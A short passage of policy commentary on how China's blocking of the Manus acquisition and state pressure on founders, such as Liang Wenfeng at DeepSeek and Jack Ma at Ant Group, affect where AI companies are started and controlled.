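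The Manus decision could also lead founders to start their companies outside China. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, says that AI companies may still expand abroad. But if China can block a company's sale because of its Chinese origins, even after it has moved to Singapore, an engineer who hopes to sell to an American buyer has a reason to leave before writing any code. Travel restrictions can keep experienced staff in the country, but they may also discourage students abroad from returning.

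Founders control many leading AI companies in both China and the United States. Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek resembles Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, but it gives him much less protection from the state. Zuckerberg can contest an order in court, fund its opponents in Congress and criticise the president in public. Jack Ma had a majority of Ant Group's votes but lost control of the company after criticising regulators in a speech.
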